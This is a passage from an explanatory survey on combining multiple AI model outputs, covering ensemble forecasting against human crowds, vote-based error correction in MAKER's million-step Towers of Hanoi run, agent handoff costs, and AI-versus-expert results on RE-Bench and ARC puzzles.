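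*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) made that comparison by giving a model four solutions that each stopped at their first answer. When all four answers were wrong, seeing the solutions lowered the model's accuracy to 15.5%, from about 28% when it solved the same problems without them. When at least two of the four were right, reading all four raised its accuracy to 88.7%, 29 points above a fresh attempt. A plain vote among the four scored 96.0% on those problems without another model call.

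## Forecasts from groups of models and groups of people

Nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known. Fifty forecasts of an election may include an excellent one, but no verifier can pick it out before the election, so a group has to combine its forecasts. Probabilities can be averaged, which keeps information that a majority vote discards. If three models put the chance of an event at 55%, 55% and 5%, a majority vote predicts that the event will happen, while the average probability is 38%.

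The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Let p be the forecast and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

(p − y)²

averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero when p equals q, so forecasters do best by giving the probability they believe. The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it.

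### Error minus disagreement

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, explain the benefit of averaging with an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published for neural networks in 1994. If p̄ is the mean of the forecasts pᵢ, then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The squared error of a group's mean forecast equals its members' average squared error minus their disagreement, measured as the variance of their forecasts. If pᵢ is a member's forecast, p̄ the mean forecast and y the outcome, this follows from writing pᵢ − y as (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over members. The cross term averages to zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

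Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 for an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. Their mean forecast is 0.75, which has a squared error of 0.0625. The difference, 0.0225, is the variance of the two forecasts, a measure of their disagreement.

The mean can never do worse than the average member, but here it did much worse than the better forecaster. To beat its best member, a group needs members who do well on different questions. If the two forecasters swap forecasts on a second event that also happens, each has an average error of 0.085 over the two questions, while the error of their mean is still 0.0625. A bias that all members share, like the one among copies of a single model, adds to everyone's error without adding disagreement.

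A plain average can also be too cautious. Suppose an event starts at 50% and two forecasters each find separate evidence that raises it to 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who knew both would put the chance at 84%, above the average of 70%. If both forecasters had read the same news report, 70% would be right. The best way to combine forecasts therefore depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps.

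### Twelve models and 925 people

In an early success for groups of models, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) took the median forecast of twelve language models on 31 yes-or-no questions from a live tournament. According to Douven's summary in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), this median was statistically indistinguishable from the forecast of a crowd of 925 people. The models answered before the events took place, so they could not have learned the outcomes in training.

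Thirty-one questions are too few to show that two crowds are equally good. If the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.2/√31, or 0.036. The study would then miss a true difference of 0.05, such as that between Brier scores of 0.15 and 0.20, about seven times in ten. It could rule out a very large human advantage, but not a moderate one.

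Larger tests often use past events, and some models' training data may include the outcomes. Douven asked 15 models about 254 questions from Manifold Markets, a prediction market that uses play money. Large commercial models at first appeared 35.8% better than small ones. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the gap was 8.9%.

Douven also compared simple averages with weights fitted to 160 earlier questions. The fitted weights beat both the averages and every individual model on the 94 later questions. A simple weighting formula did about as well as a neural network, so most of the benefit came from knowing how much to trust each model. The models could not search the web and were still less accurate than the market, even when Douven used the market's price from the date a model's training data ended.

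### Pairs of weaker models

In Douven's study, the strongest model was part of the group. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) tests something harder: whether two weaker models can beat a stronger one without using its forecasts.

Peng and colleagues took forecasts from ForecastBench, a continuing benchmark that scores forecasts of future events after the outcomes. They sorted 70 forecasters, each a model with a particular prompt and set of information, into 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18. All members of a group had answered the same set of at least 1,000 questions. In each group, they identified the forecaster with the lowest Brier score and tried every pair of the others, for a total of 1,121 pairs across the 16 groups.

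The most successful method, learned linear pooling, combines two forecasts as

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

with a cap at 1. Peng and colleagues chose the weights w₁ and w₂ to give the lowest Brier score on a random half of the questions, then tested them on the other half. A second method weights the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities.

| Method | Groups where some pair matched or beat the strongest | Pairs that matched or beat the strongest | Pairs that matched or beat both members |
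|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pooling | 11 of 16 | 28% | 96% |
| Learned log-odds pooling | 8 of 16 | 7% | 91% |
| Plain average | 8 of 16 | 6% | 66% |

Teams of more than two forecasters did little better than pairs. With learned linear pooling, some pair matched or beat the strongest forecaster in 11 groups, some trio did so in 12, and teams of four or five did so in 11.

### Could a user have picked the winning pair?

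Peng and colleagues fitted the weights in advance but picked the winning pair by its score on the test half. The largest group had 17 weaker forecasters, which make 136 pairs, and it counted as a success if any pair did well enough. The 11 in 16 figure is therefore a kind of coverage. A pair picked at random from all 1,121 would have matched or beaten the strongest forecaster 28% of the time.

A user could instead pick the pair with the best record on past questions, but Peng and colleagues do not report how well that would work. They also split the questions at random, which mixed earlier and later questions and allowed parts of the same question to fall into both halves. A user can learn only from past questions, as in Douven's test.

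The strongest forecaster also benefited from hindsight, because Peng and colleagues chose it by its test score. It probably had some luck, which made it harder to beat. When they required 4,000 or more shared questions, at least one pair succeeded in eight of nine groups, and 67% of all pairs succeeded. But the groups are far from independent trials, because many share members. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, belongs to 11 of the original 16 groups.

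### How much of the gain needs two models?

The two weights do not have to add up to one, so the formula can scale forecasts down. In the five groups with the clearest gains, the best pair's weights added up to between 0.66 and 0.79. In one of these pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large had a weight of 0.23. If both models forecast 80%, the combined forecast was 55%. This pair scored 0.152, compared with 0.180 for Claude 3 Opus, the group's strongest forecaster.

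The older models evidently overestimated how often events would happen, and correcting this does not require a second model. In a separate test on financial questions, the second member of one group's winning pair had a weight of zero to four decimal places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts, multiplied by 0.54, scored 0.201 on their own, while the strongest forecaster scored 0.247.

To check for this, Peng and colleagues rescaled each weaker forecaster separately. The best rescaled forecaster matched or beat the strongest forecaster in 7 of the 16 groups, but the best pair in only 2, so adding a second model usually helped. However, this check used a different kind of rescaling from the pairs, and they did not rescale the strongest forecaster, which might also have improved. A similar imbalance affected an earlier claim that AI had overtaken a human crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review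 of such claims, reports that the AI system scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions and the crowd scored 0.0952, but only the AI's forecasts were rescaled. Without rescaling, the AI scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

In the groups with newer models, the weights mostly summed to about one, so the formula was close to a true average and the gains were small. In one group, the strongest forecaster, GPT-5 Mini, scored 0.120, and the best pair under log-odds pooling scored 0.118.

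Success also varied by subject, with 82% of all pairs succeeding on finance but only 22% on politics. On finance, at least one pair succeeded in each of the nine groups, but the strongest forecasters scored between 0.210 and 0.247, not much better than answering 50% every time. On politics, the strongest scored between 0.075 and 0.111.

A pair that cost less than the strongest forecaster matched or beat it even less often, in only 2 of the 16 groups. A pair of openly available models, which users can run themselves, succeeded in 3 of the 10 groups where this comparison applied.

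### Third alone, but hardest to replace

Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic asked how to divide five forecasts per question among five models. Four were general-purpose models: GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The fifth was an open model from OpenAI that the researchers had trained further on forecasting. All five received the same kind of background research before answering 113 questions from a 2025 tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website.

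The best of 101 possible teams used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Aitchison and colleagues measured each model's value by removing it and finding the best team without it. Their scale gives 0 for answering 50% every time and 100 for perfect foresight. Removing Grok lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points and removing the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6, while removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1.

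Grok was only the third most accurate model by itself. GPT-5 and Gemini made such similar forecasts that either could replace the other, while Grok's differed more. In terms of the identity, Grok increased the disagreement among forecasts by more than its slightly larger error increased the average error.

The rules allowed at most three forecasts from one model, so no team could consist entirely of the best model. A separate search without this limit still favoured a mixture. But Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, as in Peng and colleagues' study. With 113 questions and no margins of error, a difference of 1.7 points could be partly chance.

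### Ranking new ventures

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) found less benefit from combining forecasters. The study used 30 technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. Models and people read the same anonymous summaries and predicted which projects would raise the most. The fundraising had not finished, so nobody could look up the results.

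Each model made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of projects in both orders, and the projects were ranked by their wins. The human forecasters were 346 managers and three investors with business-school training. The table shows how closely each ranking matched the final one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
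| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini together | 0.77 |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor together | 0.67 |
| 346 managers together | 0.19 |

The two strong models did slightly better together, but the difference was not statistically significant. Combining the top three models, all the models, all the humans, or all the models and humans gave worse results than Gemini alone. These combinations gave every member equal weight, so weak forecasters pulled the combined ranking away from those of the strong ones. Many of the models were also closely related. Apart from the smallest, the GPT-5 versions produced rankings that correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.97.

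However, nobody knew beforehand that Gemini would come first. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with 26 other projects, the correlation between the two accuracy rankings of the models was only about 0.54. A user who could not identify the best model in advance might still have preferred to combine several good ones.

The managers look better by another measure. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices. Most of the managers' mistakes were among projects that raised little. But this measure depends heavily on a few results, since one project brought in about 41% of the top five's total.

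### Models against superforecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting. Its human score is based on the group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasters. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that comparing a single model with this median was unfair to the model. Many of the leading AI entries are now groups too.

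By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top AI system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and makes the final forecast. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind also reached this level. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall that month, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*.

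The benchmark has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about data series such as share prices, and in the preliminary results 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on them. Market questions come from prediction platforms and are often about one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these too, which no AI system had done before.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, and the benchmark adjusts the scores for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells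 superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. Picking the best of 136 pairs after seeing the results creates the same problem.

On market questions, AI systems can also see the current market price, which combines many people's forecasts. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's scores, calculates the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price unchanged. On the benchmark's index, 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect, according to Epoch AI. Copying scores 70.9, the superforecasters 75.6, and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than copying. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median scored significantly better, and neither difference remains significant after correcting for the number of entries tested.

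These rankings do not show how much Cassi's system gains from using several models, because the system also does a lot of research. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville argues that research is AI's main advantage. For example, an agent from Preseen, a company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. Conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, are harder for AI. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that AI systems equaled or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but that experts still thought they were worse than top superforecasters on conditional ones.

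Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares the two kinds of group more directly, using a Metaculus contest in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, answered the same questions at the same time. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20.03 points per question.

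Four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot, but the bot team and the professional team scored almost the same. Combining forecasts may therefore have helped the bots more than it helped the humans. Adding more bots did not help, as a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question.

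## A million steps without an error

The tasks in the previous sections were separate, so a wrong answer to one did not affect the others. In many procedures, though, each step depends on the result of the one before, and an uncorrected error spoils everything after it. If every step succeeds independently with probability p, a chain of s steps succeeds with probability p^s. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes a hundred steps 37% of the time and a thousand steps about once in 23,000 tries. For a million steps the probability is around 10^(−4,365), so repeating the whole run until it works is hopeless.

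The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is a convenient test. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The player has to move all the smaller disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller ones on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so D disks take 2^D − 1 moves. Reasoning models of 2025 could solve the puzzle with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but failed completely beyond about eight. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested single models on a variant of the puzzle and found that their failures fit an accumulation of small random errors rather than a breakdown of reasoning.

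In November 2025, a team from the company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, MAKER, which used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering.

### One agent per move

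MAKER gives each move to a fresh agent, meaning a new call to the same model with an empty history. The agent receives the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The agent returns its move and the resulting position, which go to the next agent. Each prompt stays short no matter how many moves came before, and the measured error rate per move hardly changed as the team added disks.

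Several agents attempt each move. MAKER accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other, a rule that Meyerson and colleagues call first-to-ahead-by-k voting. Before counting a vote, it discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format.

### How large a lead is enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. The last assumption is the worst case, because a wrong answer is less likely to win when the wrong votes are split among several.

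Take a sequence of votes in which the right answer wins after the rival has collected w votes. The right answer then has w + k, and the sequence has probability p^(w+k)·(1 − p)^w. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the rival wins, with probability p^w·(1 − p)^(w+k). The first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Every win for the right answer has a mirror image of this kind, so the probability that the vote picks the wrong answer is

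1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

How far a result can be trusted depends only on the winner's lead, so 10 to 7 is as trustworthy as 3 to 0. The rule takes extra votes only on moves where the agents disagree. The table shows the formula's results for the 20-disk puzzle with p = 0.99.

| Lead required | Wrong result per move | Expected errors in the whole run | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
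| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by about p/(1 − p), which is 99 here. A chain can therefore become 99 times longer for one more vote of lead, and a lead of five would give a billion-step run a 90% chance. In general, if ε is the error rate per step after voting, a run of s steps is flawless with probability of about e^(−sε). For this to equal a target t, the lead must be about

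k ≈ ln(s / (−ln t)) / ln(p/(1 − p))

which grows only with the logarithm of s. The right answer gains 2p − 1 votes on its rival per vote cast, on average, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes and the cost of the whole run grows as s·ln s. The votes on one move can run in parallel, though the moves themselves cannot.

Even with logarithmic growth, a low p means many votes per move. A 90% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle requires a lead of 8 and about 10 votes per move when p = 0.9, but a lead of 40 and about 200 votes per move when p = 0.6.

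The calculation also shows why the team voted on single moves. If each agent made m moves at once, its vote would help only if its whole sequence matched another agent's. The chance of getting all m moves right is p^m. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula contains the factor 1/p^(m−1). At p = 0.99, this factor is 2.7 for a hundred moves per agent and about 23,000 for a thousand.

### Choosing a model and running the puzzle

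Meyerson and colleagues first measured error rates on a random sample of moves, which was easy because the strategy determines the correct move in every position. They compared OpenAI's small models with open models, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.2 3B. For each model that was right more than half the time, they estimated the cost of a run with a 95% chance of success.

Among the proprietary models, GPT-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected cost, thousands of dollars below the others, even though GPT-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token and o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors. The open model gpt-oss-20b would have been cheaper still, but the team didn't choose it because its hosting service was less dependable, which matters over millions of calls.

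GPT-4.1-mini needed a lead of three votes. The formula gives three as the smallest sufficient lead for error rates between roughly 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 270, and the measured rate for answers of ordinary length was on the order of 1 in 1,000. Each move therefore took at least three votes, which adds up to at least 3.1 million model calls. One of the shortest answers had 256 tokens, so the run must have produced something like 800 million tokens or more to carry out a procedure that a few lines of code can perform.

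One flawless run cannot confirm a 95% success rate, because a system with a 50% success rate would also complete half of its runs without an error. The voting record is better evidence. It shows that the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the first three rounds, as the theory predicts, and that the run would have been flawless even under a weaker rule that accepts the first answer to reach three votes.

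### Why MAKER discards suspect answers

Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one of them, the model found three legal moves where there should have been one, then repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space. MAKER discards any answer over 750 tokens. It also discards badly formatted answers, many of which a program could repair, because bad formatting often accompanies confused reasoning.

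Long or badly formatted answers were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate. Discarding them helped by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If every move had been equally difficult, this would have happened on at most one or two moves in the entire run. It happened on many more when long answers were allowed and bad formatting was repaired.

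*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) gives a simple model of why even a few shared errors matter. Each vote is wrong with probability ε, and with probability ρ all votes on a step are copies of a single draw. The error rate per step therefore cannot fall below ρ·ε, however many votes the system takes. If ε is 1 in 1,000 and ρ is 1%, that floor is 1 in 100,000, or about ten errors in a million steps. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which also uses tiny steps and voting, assumes that calls with different random seeds err independently. Over long chains, even a very small departure from that assumption is enough to invalidate the claimed reliability.

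The hardest move in the MAKER run, number 10,241, took 18 votes. The third peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2, listed from bottom to top. Some agents mistook disk 14, the first in the list, for the top disk and concluded that disk 13 could go onto it. Luckily, they disagreed about where disk 13 ended up in the list. Because votes had to match in both the move and the resulting position, their votes split between two wrong answers, and the right answer won. The format check could not catch the mistake because it confirmed only that every disk appeared exactly once, not that the position was legal.

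A pilot test had not revealed any such moves. In two runs over 10,000 sampled moves, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice. But a sample of that size has only about a 1% chance of containing any particular one of the million moves.

### What the agents did not have to do

Meyerson and colleagues gave the agents both the strategy and the division of the task, to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) accordingly describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". The researchers also barred the models from using tools. A single agent allowed to write and run a program could solve the problem alone, so the claim that no single-agent system could solve it holds only under that restriction.

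In a small additional experiment, agents based on GPT-4.1-mini worked without a supplied plan. They split a multiplication problem into two simpler tasks, split those again, and voted on each split and each result. When the winning answer had to lead by enough votes, the system solved all the tested products of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those of two six-digit numbers, far more than a single agent did. But these problems still had exact answers. To vote on steps such as choosing a research plan or designing a program, a system would need a way to decide when two differently worded proposals agree.

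Outside puzzles, an error need not be fatal, because an agent can notice it and go back, but agents seldom do. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step but 40.4% after a wrong one. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence that the agent had made an error before the run failed.

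### Steps that the model usually gets wrong

If p is below one half and the wrong votes agree, requiring a larger lead makes the right answer less likely to win. At p = 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a lead of three and under 2% of the time with a lead of ten. Voting among copies of one model has the same limit, as discussed earlier, but in a chain one such step is enough to ruin the run.

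Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The player swaps two blocks of n coloured pieces along a line by slides and jumps, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, they supplied the optimal strategy, gave each move to a fresh call and took votes until one answer led by three. OpenAI's o4-mini erred at most 8% of the time on any step of the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, its error rate was near zero on most steps but above 50% on a few.

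Their remedy, LEAD, first takes n votes on the next move and accepts a unanimous answer. If the votes differ, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made and counts the rest as votes on the current move until one answer leads by three. Looking ahead can expose a bad move through its consequences. Starting one move earlier also helps, because a model that begins with an easy step often gets the next, hard step right.

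| Model | n | Moves | Flawless with voting | Flawless with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 with voting never solved the puzzle at n = 15 because that version happened to contain positions that the model consistently misread. Length was not the cause, since the model nearly always solved the longer puzzle at n = 16. Different models had trouble with largely different positions, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that mixing models might help. LEAD can also fail, because it accepts the first votes without looking ahead if they all repeat the same mistake.

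The results are also evidence against dividing every task as finely as possible. An agent that sees only one position cannot discover that an earlier move was wrong. At the larger sizes, GPT-5.2 without voting did better making as many moves as it could before restarting than making one move per call.

### What each handoff loses

In the Towers of Hanoi, the next agent needs to know only the position of the disks. Most work leaves a longer history, and an agent that takes over must rely on a summary of it. Anchan and Sen call the resulting loss a handoff tax, h. When h is small, it is roughly the chance that a handoff causes a failure. With a handoff between consecutive steps, the success rate after L steps is at most e^(−(L−1)h), however good the voting is. Even a loss of one in a million per handoff would limit a million-step run to a 37% chance of success.

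Handing off less often has a cost too, because agents become less accurate as their history grows. If each step adds g to an agent's failure rate, the best number of steps per agent in a long task is about

√(2h/g)

If handoffs carry no penalty, this shrinks to one step per agent, which is MAKER's design. One agent should do all the steps if the failure rate is constant (g = 0).

Anchan and Sen tested the model on a ledger task in which gpt-oss-20b had to keep a running balance and some transactions referred to amounts from up to twelve steps earlier. A single agent's per-step error rate rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of history to 71% with over 36,000. The alternative was a chain of agents that each handled five transactions and wrote a note for the next agent. The formula gives an optimum of just under five transactions per agent.

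Over 20 transactions, the single agent reached the correct final balance on 49 of 100 ledgers and the chain on 64. Over 100 transactions, the single agent succeeded on none and the chain on 10. The agents did not vote. The formula's inputs came from separate measurements on the same task, so a developer could make the same calculation before building such a chain. But a 10% success rate over a hundred steps is far worse than a million steps without an error, and it is probably a better guide to work in which the next agent needs to know more than the current position.

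### Agent networks as error-correcting codes

Engineers have long built reliable communication systems from unreliable parts. For example, a low-density parity-check code adds checks to a message, each covering only a few bits, so the receiver can work out lost bits from those that arrived. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) applies the theory of these codes to agents that verify parts of a task, such as the steps of a proof.

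In their model, each agent holds one claim that is true or false, and each verifier tests a small group of claims together. Agents may abstain, verifiers may return nothing and messages may get lost. Suppose a verifier tests whether steps 1, 2 and 3 of a proof are all valid. If the test passes, it confirms all three steps at once. If it fails, it identifies step 3 as the invalid step only when other agents have already confirmed steps 1 and 2.

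Coding theory predicts how far such deductions spread. In a standard code where each bit belongs to three checks and each check covers six bits, let ε be the share of bits lost and x the share of messages still unresolved. One round of checking changes x to

ε·(1 − (1 − x)^5)²

A check can restore a bit only if its other five bits are known, which has probability (1 − x)^5. A lost bit stays lost if neither of its two other checks can restore it. Starting from x = ε, repeated rounds bring x to zero if ε is below about 0.43. Above that threshold, the process stalls with many bits missing. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik derive similar recursions for the tests that agents use in practice, and show that abstaining agents, failing verifiers and lost messages affect the threshold separately, so a designer cannot treat them as a single noise level.

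Small networks can also stall below the threshold. If two doubtful steps are only tested together, and those tests fail, further rounds of messages cannot show which step is wrong. Coding theorists call such a cluster a stopping set. Resolving it requires another test that separates the two steps, and adding agents or rounds does not help.

The theory assumes that any verdict an agent returns is correct. It therefore suits proof checkers, which may time out but almost never accept a wrong proof. In MAKER, the difficulty was confident wrong answers shared by several agents. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik leave both wrong messages and correlated failures to future work.

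## Repeated attempts compared with human performance

In tests against people, AI systems that used several attempts or agents have often done better. They have outperformed experts at short research-engineering tasks, the average person at abstract puzzles, general physicians at difficult diagnoses, and human teams at inventing ideas. In forecasting, a team of bots matched a team of professionals. On diagnoses and ideas, however, one model already outperformed people with a single attempt, and extra attempts or agents only increased the lead.

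### Research engineering with equal time

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, released RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, in 2024. One task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip, and another is to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to answer questions. A program scores each solution. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the human baseline was 71 eight-hour attempts by more than 60 experts.

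METR gave agents and experts the same total time, calculated as the time limit per run multiplied by the number of runs. Eight hours could be one eight-hour run or sixteen half-hour runs, and only the best run counted. With two hours in total, the best AI system scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best AI system.

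At small budgets, the agents' main advantage was probably speed. An agent can write and test a program within minutes, while a person first has to read the unfamiliar code. At larger budgets, each further short run adds less, and no run can build on another's results. If the scores of half-hour runs followed a normal distribution, the best of 4 runs (two hours) would on average be 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 (eight hours) 1.77, and the best of 64 (32 hours) 2.34.

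In a longer run, an agent can build on its earlier work, but the agents of the time often failed to do so. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) examined failed runs on a wider set of METR's tasks. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating actions that had already failed. OpenAI's later o1 model rarely did this, but it gave up too early in 16 of 32 failures.

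The experts' 32-hour score also came from repeated attempts. Each human attempt lasted about eight hours, so the score is the best of four attempts, mostly by different people. The experts' lead therefore shows how much better the best of four experts is than a typical one, rather than what one expert would achieve with 32 hours.

### Research tasks since 2024

Later models needed fewer attempts to match the experts. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (February 2025) reported that the model performed as well as a 24th-percentile expert when both had eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting a run as successful only if it reached the average score of human runs lasting seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives success rates by this standard, taken from METR's published logs.

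| Model | Runs that reached the average expert score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

These are rates for single runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took part in the 2024 comparison, reached the average expert's score in only 9% of its runs, which suggests that the near-tie at eight hours depended on keeping the best of many runs. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, reached that score in almost every run, so it did not need repeated attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same month but succeeded in only 25% of its runs. Because the threshold is an average, a model can pass it without beating the best expert.

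RE-Bench's tasks are now too short to measure the strongest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less and that METR needed longer ones. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that by May, Claude Mythos Preview had completed some tasks that take skilled people about 16 hours, although METR considers measurements at that length noisy.

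Agents succeed less often in the everyday work of an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of its research tasks completed by agents rose between March and October 2026 from 13% to 35% for tasks requiring four to eight hours of human work, and from 23% to 46% for those requiring two to four hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day, and those of a researcher at the 90th percentile cost $23,000.

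A likely reason for the gap between 97% and 35% is that RE-Bench tasks are self-contained and come with a scoring program. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those without clear feedback.

Open-ended research provides even less feedback. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents received the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars for computing and six days. The papers' human authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both results. According to the full study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents could handle all the engineering, including debugging and hundreds of experiments. But they dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and spent less than half of their budget for model calls. When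 they reviewed their own drafts, they found many of the faults that the human reviewers later criticised, but they mostly responded by adding caveats.

There were only two cases, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach. Even so, the unspent money suggests that a larger budget would not have helped. In these two cases the agents had to judge for themselves which direction was promising, and did so badly, whereas on RE-Bench a program can show an agent which of sixteen attempts is best.

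Using several agents can also improve results without bringing them close to human level. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives results from PaperArena, a benchmark of scientific research tasks. For all nine models tested, a multi-agent system scored higher than a single agent. The best multi-agent system, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, scored 38.8%, while experts with PhDs scored 83.5%.

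### ARC puzzles with 6 and 1,024 attempts

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC-AGI test, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported results for a preview of OpenAI's o3 model with two different numbers of attempts per puzzle.

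| | 6 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
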